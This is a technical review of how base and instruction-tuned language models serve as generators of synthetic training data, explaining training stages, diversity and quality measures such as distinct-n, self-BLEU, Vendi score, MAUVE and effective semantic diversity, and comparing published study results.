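# Diversity and quality in synthetic data from base and instruction-tuned language models

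## How base and instruction-tuned models write training data

In work on language models, synthetic data is text that a model writes for training or testing models. Developers now use it at almost every stage of building a model. Yan's *How to Generate and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning* sorts the uses by stage. Some synthetic text goes into pretraining. Microsoft's small phi-1.5 model, for example, learned from 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of machine-written textbooks. Other synthetic text consists of requests paired with answers, for fine-tuning an existing model, or of ranked answers, for teaching a model which replies people prefer. Synthetic text can also replace users' private records or copyrighted work. It can fill test sets too, which *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) suggests for fields where real examples are scarce.

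The generator, the model that writes the training data, can be a base model or an instruction-tuned model. A base model has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model (a tuned model, for short) is a base model trained further to follow requests. Studies usually find that base models write varied texts with many mistakes, while tuned models write clean texts that resemble one another. Either flaw makes the data less useful to the student, the model that trains on it. For example, a thousand correct maths problems about a child buying apples are effectively one problem repeated, while problems on varied subjects teach wrong arithmetic if their answers are wrong.

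### From next-token prediction to a chat model

A language model takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. During pretraining, a developer runs it over trillions of tokens and adjusts its parameters, step by step, so that the token that actually followed gets a higher probability. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

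p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

To generate text, the software samples a token, meaning that it draws one at random according to these probabilities. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end. The same prompt can therefore yield a different text on each run. The temperature is a number that adjusts the probabilities before each draw. Values above 1 flatten them, so that unlikely tokens come up more often, and values below 1 sharpen them.

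This procedure does not train a model to follow instructions. Given the line "Write a maths problem for a ten-year-old", a base model could reasonably continue with another item from a teacher's to-do list instead of writing the problem.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step towards a model that follows requests. The developer collects example requests and the answers the model should give, then continues next-token training on them. This training reduces the model's error only on the answer's tokens, with the request serving as context. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes one such run on 200,000 conversations, half of them general chat and the rest science questions and software repairs.

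Preference tuning uses judgements of which of two replies is better, so it doesn't need an ideal answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate reward model to predict people's choices, then adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its replies higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. For maths and code, a program can check several attempts at each problem, and reinforcement learning then makes the successful attempts more probable.

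The order of the training stages and the amount of data in each vary. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the stages and amounts for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, a model family from the non-profit institute Ai2. The base model was trained on more than 6 trillion tokens. The version that reasons step by step before answering then went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on some 2.3 million worked solutions, direct preference optimization (DPO) on about 200,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. The worked solutions were synthetic, generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Ai2 also released variants trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

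Tuned models also use a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers that show where the user's message begins and ends and where the reply should start. In the sample code for Ergo, a publicly downloadable model from Amazon, the programmer writes a plain message and labels it as the user's. A library function then wraps the message in the markers and adds the one that opens the model's turn before the model runs. The tuned model is still continuing a text, in this case a transcript that stops where the answer should begin.

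### Asking each kind for a maths problem

Zhu and colleagues published the prompts they used to generate grade-school maths problems with both kinds of model. The prompt for the base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, introduces a few examples of word problems that a bright middle-school pupil could solve, then gives three, each between a start marker and an end marker. In one, a church has 120 members, 40% of them adults, and the pupil must work out how many more children than adults there are. The prompt contains no instruction to write a problem, but it ends with another start marker after the third example, so the most likely continuation is a fourth problem. This technique, in which the model continues a pattern set by examples in the prompt, is called few-shot prompting.

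The researchers instructed the tuned version of the same Llama model to write one such problem in a set format, with the question first, then brief reasoning and the answer, and nothing else. They included the same three examples in this prompt too, to keep the comparison fair. But instructions can also include requirements that are hard to convey through a list of examples, such as "make it different from the problems so far" or "write it as this person would". Zhu and colleagues tried such requirements only on tuned models, because base models follow complex instructions badly.

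A base model's errors are usually visible in a single item. The model may write a sensible question and then answer it incorrectly, as in the worked example in *BARE*. It may rely too heavily on the prompt, as Llama's base model did when it repeated phrases from the examples on a programming task. It may also fail to stop. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) gave instructions alone to untuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, and mostly got irrelevant, repetitive text that continued for too long.

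A tuned model does less of this, and its typical weakness is visible only across many outputs. Zhu and colleagues had the two Llama models each write 500 messages for a collection of twenty internet newsgroups and let them choose the groups. The base model missed one group, while the tuned model missed at least six. Someone checking one item at a time can catch a wrong answer but not a missing newsgroup, because each message looks fine by itself.

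### How tuned models became the usual generators

Two papers that did much to popularise synthetic fine-tuning data appeared a day apart in December 2022, as Yan notes. One used a base model to generate its data, and the other used an instruction-tuned model.

Wang and colleagues generated their data with untuned GPT-3. They wrote 175 tasks by hand and showed the model eight instructions at a time, as a numbered list to continue. Later, two of the eight came from the model's own earlier output. They then used few-shot prompts to have GPT-3 write an input and an output for each new instruction. They removed instructions that were too similar to existing ones, using a cut-off of 0.7 on ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked instances.

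One of the researchers then read 200 of the generated examples, chosen at random. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, but only 58% had an acceptable output, and only 54% were valid in every field. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the full set still raised its score on a benchmark of unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 points, within a point of the version that OpenAI had tuned with human-written demonstrations.

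In *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) collected 68,478 items from text-davinci-002, a tuned descendant of GPT-3, using only 15 hand-made examples. They showed the model three examples at a time and had it write a fourth. They sampled instructions and inputs loosely to get variety, but had the model choose the most probable token at each step of the outputs to get accuracy. Of the 200 items they checked, 113 were correct. Of the other 87 (43.5%), 43 had wrong outputs, 35 had inputs that did not match the task, and 9 had instructions that made no sense.

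On these figures the tuned generator was only slightly better, 43.5% against 46%. That comparison is weak evidence because the two teams used different seed examples, filters and judges. A small experiment in *Unnatural Instructions* is more informative. Honovich and colleagues trained the same 11-billion-parameter student on 2,000 items at a time and changed only the generator. When the tuned model wrote everything, the student scored 48.7 on a set of validation tasks. When untuned GPT-3 wrote the instructions and inputs, and the tuned model wrote only the outputs, the student scored 44.2. When GPT-3 wrote the outputs as well, the score fell to 4.1.

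The 4.1 was low because untuned GPT-3 often began with the right answer but failed to produce the token that ends a text, and so repeated itself or went off topic. A student model that learns to do the same will do badly on a test that measures overlap with a reference answer. Honovich and colleagues thought that trimming the outputs might have fixed this, but did not try it. The 4.1 is therefore poor evidence of what GPT-3 knew. The 44.2 is better evidence that a base model can think up useful tasks, and it suggests dividing the work, as in BARE, where a base model writes drafts and a tuned model corrects them.

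The two papers also offer early evidence that a training set needs both quality and variety. Wang and colleagues improved quality alone by keeping GPT-3's instructions and inputs and having a newer tuned model rewrite the outputs. The resulting student did 10% better in human ratings. Honovich and colleagues had a model rephrase each instruction without changing its content. Their student gained 8.7 points on a benchmark of basic language skills, and rephrasing still helped there when they held the size of the training set constant. The student lost 2.6 points on the benchmark whose style the original instructions followed, as one would roughly expect if the gain came from variety of format.

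Developers mostly relied on tuned models instead of splitting the work between base and tuned models, since one tuned model could write both the request and the answer and stop when it had finished. Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of Meta's first Llama model, reused the 175 tasks from *Self-Instruct* but took its 52,000 items from the tuned text-davinci-003, at a reported cost of under $500. Microsoft trained Orca on a million answers from GPT-4 and five million from GPT-3.5. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues argued against what they called a common assumption, that sampling from tuned models is sufficient.

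### Base models in late 2026

Base models are still available for use as generators. OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, trained its Prelude 9B on about 10 trillion tokens and released it on 2 December 2026 as a base model only. A tuned version is still to come, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026). Two days before Prelude's release, Ai2 announced Olmicro, five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters) from throughout their training. The European Open Source AI Index, which tracks releases of base weights and finished models separately, lists base models for Olmo 3, Apertus and SmolLM3. Its *EuroLLM* entry lists both a base and a tuned version of a 22-billion-parameter model from December 2025. Researchers also still use somewhat older base models from large companies. *Pre-training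 interventions, ex post facto* (2026), for example, builds on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B Base. Other announcements focus on the finished model. Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo as an "agentic reasoning model", meaning one that plans and carries out tasks with tools.

The term "base model" has become harder to define. *Position* (2025), a critique of the way researchers test base models for reasoning, defines a base model as one that has gone through only pretraining. But it counts midtraining as part of pretraining, a late phase in which the developer switches to a smaller and more specialised body of text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out that midtraining has no standard definition, and that its data often include text already formatted as instructions. A model can therefore meet *Position*'s definition and still have seen many requests with their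 answers. Coding models such as GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next went through hundreds of billions of tokens of midtraining on long records of agents' work and similar material, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026).

Synthetic text also enters base models' training data unintentionally, because the web now contains so much of it. For this reason, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively "clean" base model, whereas outsiders cannot rule out that Llama or Mistral models were trained on other models' output.

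The extreme case is *It's All Training* (2026), which describes a 600-million-parameter model pretrained entirely on synthetic text, with instruction following and answer formats written into it. The model could produce valid multiple-choice answers without fine-tuning, while two models of the same design, pretrained on web pages and documents, could not do so until they were fine-tuned. The synthetic-data model could reasonably be called either a base model or a tuned one.

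Such training mixes may limit how far older results apply to newer models. The GPT-3 model that could not stop was trained before they were common. A base model of 2026 may well write tidier samples, and perhaps less varied ones, before any tuning. Finding out why requires the training data, and many developers release only the weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, puts Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM in that group, and names Olmo and SmolLM among the families that come with data and code. OpenEuroLLM has so far published only part of the training data for Prelude. It has released the data for the main phase, and checkpoints from before and after the final phase of around two trillion tokens, but GeekRadar reports that the data for that final phase are still in preparation.

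## How diversity and quality are measured

Whether a base model writes more varied text than its tuned version depends partly on how researchers define variety. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) distinguishes diversity of form, or differences in wording, from diversity of content, or differences in meaning. Two programs that do the same thing can share almost no lines, and maths problems that differ by one phrase can need different methods. Crowdworkers in the study answered the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" One set of answers included "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?" Another included "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". The answers in the second set all mean the same thing, so they vary only in form.

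### Counting words and phrases

The oldest measures count n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number. "The dog ran" and "the dog slept" contain four two-word sequences, three of them different, so their distinct-2 score is 0.75.

Longer texts get lower scores, because phrases like "of the" recur in any long text. This matters when a base model and a tuned model write at different lengths. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) corrects for length by dividing the number of different n-grams, U, by the number that random drawing would produce. For T n-grams in total and a vocabulary of V items:

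EAD = U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

For short texts, the divisor is close to T, so EAD is nearly the same as distinct-n. For longer texts, the divisor grows more slowly than T, which offsets distinct-n's penalty for length. Karouzos and colleagues average EAD over n-grams of one to five words.

Self-BLEU measures how much the texts in a set overlap. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation metric that scores a text by how many n-grams it shares with reference texts. Self-BLEU computes this score for each text, using the others as references, and averages the results. A high value means the texts are similar, so researchers often report 1 − self-BLEU, which rises with diversity.

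### Measuring distance in meaning

To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Mean pairwise cosine distance is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs. For K texts with vectors e₁ to e_K:

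D = 1 − (2 / (K(K − 1))) × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

Zhu and colleagues report the average similarity itself, so a lower score means more varied data. The average similarity was 0.421 for maths problems from the tuned Llama model and 0.313 for those from the base model. They compared all the problems in the dataset with one another. Karouzos and colleagues instead compare 16 answers to the same prompt and then average over prompts. The two methods can give different results, because a model that answers each prompt the same way every time can still produce a varied dataset from varied prompts.

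The Vendi score turns the same similarities into a count. *The Vendi Score* (2022) describes it as the effective number of dissimilar items in a sample. The calculation starts from a K × K table of all pairwise similarities, divided by K. The eigenvalues of this table, λ₁ to λ_K, add up to 1 and show how the set's variation is spread over independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

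Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Ten identical texts have a Vendi score of 1, and ten completely dissimilar texts have a score of 10. Two pairs of duplicates score 2 if the pairs have nothing in common. Karouzos and colleagues warn that when the Vendi score and the cosine distance use the same embeddings, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Researchers can measure topic coverage without embeddings by listing the categories a dataset should contain and counting how many appear, as Zhu and colleagues did with the twenty newsgroups. This count ignores proportions, so a newsgroup with one message counts as much as one with a hundred.

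Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, split diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread over them) and disparity (how different the categories are). They tested embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 items, some simulated and some from Wikipedia, changing one component at a time. Mean pairwise distance is the most commonly used measure, but several others performed better on all three components. Graph Entropy, which links the items' embeddings into a network and measures its structure, performed best overall.

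One weakness of mean pairwise distance is that it may rise only slightly even when variety increases a lot. Suppose that all topics are equally far apart and that texts on the same topic are identical. Going from 10 equally common topics to 50 then raises the mean distance only from 90% to 98% of the distance between topics.

### Collision probability and effective choices

When outputs are short or fall into categories, a simpler measure is the probability that two independent samples are the same. This is the collision probability, the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible outputs:

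C = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

If a model gives one answer with probability 0.7 and three others with probability 0.1 each, the sum of the squared probabilities is C = 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52. The effective number of choices is 1/C, or about 1.9, so the model is about as varied as one that picks evenly between two answers. An even split over four answers would give C = 0.25 and 4 effective choices.

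Other counts give different results for the same model. Topic coverage would be 4, since all four answers occur. The Vendi formula gives about 2.6 if the four answers are completely dissimilar, because entropy gives rare answers more weight than squaring does.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) uses collision probability, the chance that two randomly chosen characters have the same name, to study 44,782 stories by 20 models. A name that occurs c times among N characters contributes c(c − 1) / (N(N − 1)) to the estimate. With ordinary prompting, the collision probability was 7.3% on average, the same as picking at random from about 14 equally likely names.

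Longer texts almost never match exactly, so Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, also use a version of collision probability that replaces "same or different" with a similarity between 0 and 1. With cosine similarity, this version equals 1 minus the mean cosine distance. They divide the model's collision probability by that of a target, such as human answers to the same question. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do. A ratio below 1 means the model is more varied than people, which they call over-dispersion.

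Both happened with the four small tuned models tested. On social surveys, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 before any further training. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one tuned model wrote more varied programs than human programmers did. More variety is not always better when the aim is to imitate real data.

### Where the measures disagree

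In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) ran several of these measures on sets of four sentences that they had altered in known ways. The sentences in each original set had to use the same few words, such as "couple", "dog", "walk" and "park". In one version, they kept two of the sentences and replaced the other two with rewordings of one they had kept. In another, they had a model write grammatical but nonsensical sentences, and in a third they shuffled the words of each original sentence. The table gives average scores for sentences by GPT-4-turbo, where a higher score always means more variety.

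| Measure | Original sentences | Three wordings of one sentence, plus another | Nonsense | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − self-BLEU, three-word runs (%) | 79.5 | 63.3 | 81.0 | 96.8 |
| Distinct-4 (%) | 93.0 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 99.9 |
| Mean cosine distance (× 100) | 26.8 | 17.5 | 42.0 | 27.6 |
| Vendi score on embeddings (order 0.5) | 2.67 | 2.08 | 2.59 | 2.72 |

Distinct-4 hardly falls when three of the four sentences have the same meaning, while the cosine distance drops by a third. Shuffling the words brings both n-gram measures close to their maximum but barely changes the embedding measures. Nonsense, however, raises the cosine distance by more than half. A program that drew words at random from a dictionary would score very high on distinct-n, but its output would be useless as training data.

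Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more varied and checked how often each measure agreed with its choice. Self-BLEU on three-word runs agreed 73.5% of the time for well-formed sentences written by GPT-4-turbo, but 27.6% of the time for nonsense and shuffled sentences, far below the 50% expected by chance. This version of the Vendi score agreed about 80% of the time for both.

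Stories that differ only in their names are a harder case. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had models write stories with placeholders for the characters, then filled in names that had not come up too often. Name collisions fell from 7.3% to 0.4%, the rate expected if names were picked evenly from 250 names. The method changes nothing else in the story, and they leave variety beyond names as an open problem. Other details repeat too. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) found in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* that 88.3% of 20,000 generated stories contained words from a list of 11, which includes settings and professions such as lighthouses and clockmakers.

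Plots are difficult to compare by counting shared phrases. *Echoes in AI* (2025) found that a language model's answers about whether stories share plot elements matched human judgement better than existing similarity measures, which mostly rely on n-gram overlap. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) has a model treat two stories as graphs of events and estimate how many changes would turn one graph into the other. These estimates matched judgements of story structure better than measures of semantic similarity did.

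Embedding-based measures can also overstate diversity when texts differ mainly in superficial details. When Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write maths problems in the role of various people, average similarity fell to 0.308, slightly below the base model's 0.313. On inspection, the problems differed more in incidental details that suited each role than in content.

The disagreement also appears in a direct comparison of base and tuned models. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three multiple-choice benchmarks. For every question, they sampled five rationales, short explanations of the chosen answer. They measured variety across the five with 1 − self-BLEU, and surface word variety with Unique-2, the proportion of distinct two-word sequences.

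Variety across rationales was lower for the tuned model in all nine comparisons. The largest drop was Mistral's on grade-school science, from 0.813 to 0.626. Unique-2 fell in six comparisons and rose in three. On the commonsense benchmark, Mistral's Unique-2 rose from 0.719 to 0.750, while its 1 − self-BLEU fell from 0.833 to 0.745.

Differences in length or in the chosen answer could have caused this, so Proskurina and colleagues repeated the commonsense comparison with both held equal. For Mistral and Llama, Unique-2 was still about 0.05 higher after tuning, and 1 − self-BLEU was still lower, by 0.069 and 0.012 respectively. The two results are compatible because a rationale that avoids repeating itself raises Unique-2, even if all five rationales use similar phrases, which lowers 1 − self-BLEU.

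Tuning also made the models more confident in every comparison, often without making them more accurate. Llama's accuracy on the science questions stayed at 82.2%, while the average probability it gave of being right rose from 49% to 90%. Greater confidence came with more uniform explanations on some measures but not others. On the commonsense questions, Mistral most often combined lower uncertainty with higher diversity by Unique-2 but lower diversity by 1 − self-BLEU.

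Neither measure in this study captures meaning. Karouzos and colleagues measured it with embeddings and found a similar split in Olmo 3, where variety of wording held steady or rose while variety of meaning narrowed.

### Four meanings of quality

"Quality" is at least as ambiguous as "diversity". Papers on synthetic data use it for four things that can come apart.

A text is valid if it meets the minimum requirements for use. For example, a program must run, and an instruction must describe a task that someone could do. How many texts pass depends on which requirements the researcher chooses. Many items in the *Self-Instruct* data had a valid instruction but failed when the input and output also had to be valid.

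For maths and code, a program can check whether an answer is correct. Karouzos and colleagues report the accuracy of a single answer, the accuracy of the most common answer among 16, and pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Pass@16 depends on variety as well as accuracy, since 16 copies of the same wrong answer all fail.

Polish is how well written a text seems, and researchers now usually have a language model judge it. Formatting strongly affects these judgments. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five judge models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple code for headings, bullets and bold type. Four of the five chose the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time. Two human annotators compared 30 of the pairs and chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. A tuned model that formats its answers heavily can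 therefore score higher on "quality" without being more useful.

Fidelity is how closely a synthetic set matches the distribution of a real one. Unlike the other three, it is a property of the whole set. A thousand correct, well-written problems about apples would have low fidelity to a real maths textbook. Real texts can also be clumsy or wrong, so a set that closely matches them may score badly on polish and correctness.

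### Comparing synthetic texts with real ones

MAUVE is a common measure of fidelity. The software embeds all the texts from both sets and sorts them into clusters. This gives two distributions, P for the shares of real texts in each cluster and Q for the shares of synthetic texts. The software then mixes them in varying proportions, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and calculates how far P and Q each lie from the mixture. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they separate. Each mixture gives one point on a curve, with the coordinates

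exp(−c × KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−c × KL(P‖R))

where c is a fixed scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under this curve. It is 1 when the two distributions are identical and close to 0 when they hardly overlap. The score falls if the model writes things that people don't write, and also if it leaves out things that they do. A low MAUVE score alone therefore can't show whether a generator is too erratic or too repetitive.

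Zhu and colleagues introduced the indistinguishability rate, a measure for single texts. They give a judge model, such as GPT-4o, one synthetic text and three real ones, tell it that one of the four is of low quality, and ask it to find that one by looking for unnatural phrasing, unclear structure or unusual difficulty. The rate is how often the judge fails to pick the synthetic text, which would be 75% if it guessed at random.

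Maths problems from the base Llama model scored 44% and those from the tuned one 51%, so the judge usually found something wrong with the base model's work. Emails scored 74.5% and 85%. Newsgroup messages that a base model drafted and a tuned model revised scored 93%, meaning the judge picked the synthetic message only 7% of the time and each of the three real ones about 31% of the time, so the real messages looked worse to it than the synthetic one.

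Zhu and colleagues explain this by typicality. A generator that sticks to the most common patterns produces nothing odd, whereas real collections contain unusual items, which the judge mistakes for poor ones. This explanation is plausible, but it undermines the rate as a measure of quality. A perfect generator, one that drew from exactly the same distribution as the real texts, would score 75%, while one that wrote only the most ordinary messages could score 90%. Adding variety by including unusual texts will probably look like a loss of quality, so part of the trade-off between diversity and quality comes from the measurement.

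The same problem could affect human ratings. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to prefer answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even among equally correct ones. Checks of correctness are safer, because an unusual maths problem with the right answer still passes. Rates well below 75%, like those for maths, may reflect real errors, such as the base model's wrong answers. But copying can also raise the rate. The base model scored 57% on the programming task where it repeated phrases from its prompt, while the tuned model scored 49%.

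Scores on diversity measures often rise when texts get worse. A study that combines such a measure with a quality judge that favours typical text is likely to find a trade-off between diversity and quality, regardless of which models it tests.

### How well automatic measures match human judgement

Tevet and Berant first varied a model's temperature and checked whether each measure of diversity rose with it. Distinct-n, which is based on counting distinct phrases, had a rank correlation with temperature of 0.76 to 0.91 across three tasks, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The correlation for human ratings of diversity was lower, at 0.69 to 0.81. In a second test, crowdworkers wrote five different responses to a prompt and then reworded one of them five times. Distinct-n scored only 0.33 to 0.57 at telling these two kinds of set apart, compared with 0.59 to 0.77 for the best embedding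 measure and 0.63 to 0.85 for human raters. Distinct-n therefore works well for changes in wording, but people are better at noticing changes in meaning.

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a language model instead. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more varied, it chose the second one 87% of the time, even though the order was random. They then had it score each set from 1 to 5 and averaged the scores over five runs. On 70 pairs, the preferences implied by these scores matched those of individual human annotators 80.6% of the time on average. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the match could hardly have been much higher.

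*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) compared human and model-judge ratings of how varied answers were on 18 prompts. Both usually found that a method of training for variety gave more varied answers than the baseline. The published scores have a correlation of only about 0.4 across the prompts, although the paper calls them highly correlated. The judge was much less reliable at identifying the prompts where variety increased most than at identifying which method gave more varied answers.

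*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) found something similar on a larger scale, with more than 58,000 responses. Model judges, embeddings and n-gram measures agreed on which methods gave more varied or novel output, but agreed less about individual outputs. When generators differ greatly, the choice of measure may matter little. For instance, *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) used human raters and three automatic methods on ten models, and found that the models' stories were consistently more alike than human ones.

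People also find it hard to judge variety separately from quality. In pilot tests, Tevet and Berant found that raters gave low diversity scores to varied sets of poor texts. They then had raters judge the quality of one response first and told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) suggests that the same effect may have influenced its comparison of three training methods. Raters gave one method's stories 1.8 out of 5 for quality and 2.95 for diversity. That diversity rating was lower, relative to the other methods, than automatic measures had indicated. The paper proposes making diversity scores depend on quality.

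Effective semantic diversity counts differences in meaning only among texts that pass a validity or quality test. This seems sensible for training data, because a broken program adds nothing useful to a dataset, however unusual it is.

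## Diversity counted only among usable texts

Much of the variety in a base model's output comes from unusable texts. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) built a diversity measure to which unusable texts contribute nothing. Base models wrote the most varied programs and stories by ordinary measures, but tuned models generally scored higher on this one.

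In a telecommunications study, *Think Less, Label Better* (2025), only 3.4% of a base model's output was usable, compared with 76.9% of a tuned model's. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) grouped the outputs of Llama 3 8B by meaning. The base version's outputs formed 3.15 times as many groups, while the tuned version's average quality score was 5.95 times as high. A developer can't tell from these two ratios which model wrote more texts that were both good and different, since many of the base model's groups may have contained only bad texts. To find out, the developer would have to count only the groups that contain a good text.

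### Counting valid, distinct drafts

Suppose a model writes K drafts for one prompt. A validity test V(g) gives draft g a 1 if it is usable and a 0 if it is not, and S(g) stands for the draft's meaning. Shypula and colleagues define effective semantic diversity as the number of different meanings among the valid drafts, divided by the number of all drafts:

E = |{S(g) : V(g) = 1}| / K

Invalid and repeated drafts both lower the score, because each uses up a sample without adding a new usable text. In an invented example, a base model and a tuned model each write 32 drafts. If 20% of the base model's drafts are valid and 95% of those are distinct, it produces 32 × 0.20 × 0.95, or about 6 distinct valid drafts. If 80% of the tuned model's drafts are valid and only 50% of those are distinct, it produces 32 × 0.80 × 0.50, or about 13, which is twice as many despite far more repetition.

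This share falls as K grows. If a model can express only a finite number of meanings, it eventually runs out of new ones while the number of drafts keeps rising, so E approaches zero. That makes E unsuitable for comparing sets of different sizes, such as the valid programs from two models. For those, Shypula and colleagues use an average over all pairs of drafts:

P = (2 / (K(K − 1))) × Σ d(gᵢ, gⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

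Here d is 0 if both drafts are invalid, or if both are valid and mean the same. Otherwise it is 1, including when only one draft is valid. This means broken programs can raise a model's score. A model that writes the same working program 32 times scores 0, but if half of those drafts were broken, it would score just over 0.5. A version of the formula in the paper's appendix avoids this by setting d to 0 whenever either draft is invalid.

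The flaw probably had little effect on the published results. According to the appendix, most of the experiments used the simple share E, and the pairwise score was needed only for comparisons among valid programs, where no mixed pairs exist. For stories, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini rate quality and similarity on scales from 0 to 1, and set d to the product of the two stories' quality scores and their dissimilarity, so a poor story counts for little even if it is unusual.

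### The programming tasks and the models

Programs suit this measure because a computer can check both parts of it. Shypula and colleagues took 108 competition problems and removed the goal from each, leaving a description of the input, an example, and the name of a function to write. One task supplies a list of entries with four real numbers each, and the model decides what to compute from them. Each task has at least ten test inputs. A program is valid if it runs without an error and returns something on every test input. Two programs have the same meaning if they return the same outputs on all of them.

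Two valid programs can count as distinct even if they differ very little. For example, a function that adds 1 to its input and another that adds 2 count as distinct, though a student model would learn little from having both. The measure captures how many different working programs a model writes, which is only part of what a training set needs.

The study compared 19 models built on four Llama base models, two from Llama 2 and two from Llama 3.1. Some were Meta's tuned versions. Others came from Tulu, a separate series with models saved after SFT, after DPO and, for Llama 3.1, after reinforcement learning (RL). Each model wrote 3,456 programs, 32 per task, under each of three prompts. The first prompt gave only instructions, the second added two examples, and the third also asked the model to describe its function before writing it. For prose, the researchers used 100 story prompts.

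The table shows Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' mean scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. Positive numbers mean the second group scored higher. The columns for ordinary diversity use embeddings for programs and the judge's similarity ratings for stories, both without regard to quality.

| Comparison | Programs, effective diversity | Programs, ordinary diversity | Stories, effective diversity | Stories, ordinary diversity |
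|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, then all tuned | 1.34 | −1.53 | 1.50 | −3.60 |
| Base, then SFT | 1.36 | −0.42 (not significant) | 1.66 | −2.61 |
| Base, then DPO or RL | 1.29 | −2.29 | 1.53 | −4.58 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.39 (not significant) | −1.52 | 0.96 | −1.61 |
| SFT, then RL | 2.49 | −2.29 | 2.76 | −4.67 |

The signs are opposite in every row. Whether tuning "reduces diversity" depends, on these figures, entirely on whether broken programs and bad stories count.

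Tuning did narrow what the models wrote, though. Among valid programs alone, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than SFT models (d = −1.31), and the effect was clearest in the RL models (d = −3.12). The preference-tuned models were still more diverse overall because many more of their programs ran. Karouzos and colleagues likewise found that some of the diversity lost in Olmo 3 came from removing errors and some from real narrowing, in proportions that depended on the task.

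Shypula and colleagues repeated the programming experiment with a stricter test that required each program to return a list of fewer than 1,000 integers. The advantage of tuned over base models barely changed (Cohen's d = 1.27). There is less evidence for the comparison between SFT and RL, which includes only three RL models, each under three prompts. Cohen's d is also hard to use when planning a dataset, because it shows that one group of models scored consistently higher than another but not how many extra programs a developer would get.

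### The scores for stories

The appendix also lists the story scores for each model, and they support only part of the summary statistics. This table shows the scores for each version of Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the three prompts, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Version | Quality | Diversity ignoring quality | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.9 | 71.7 | 9.3 |
| Tulu, after SFT | 57.2 | 58.6 | 19.4 |
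| Tulu, after DPO | 88.4 | 31.6 | 19.2 |
| Tulu, after RL (PPO) | 89.1 | 28.2 | 18.8 |
| Meta's own tuned version | 28.6 | 51.0 | 4.0 |

SFT doubled the base model's effective diversity. DPO then raised quality by a further 31 points, but made the stories so much more alike that effective diversity did not change. Across all four model sizes, the SFT and DPO versions of Tulu also have the same average effective diversity, 16.9. These equal averages are hard to reconcile with the effect of 0.96 in favour of DPO that the paper reports for stories.

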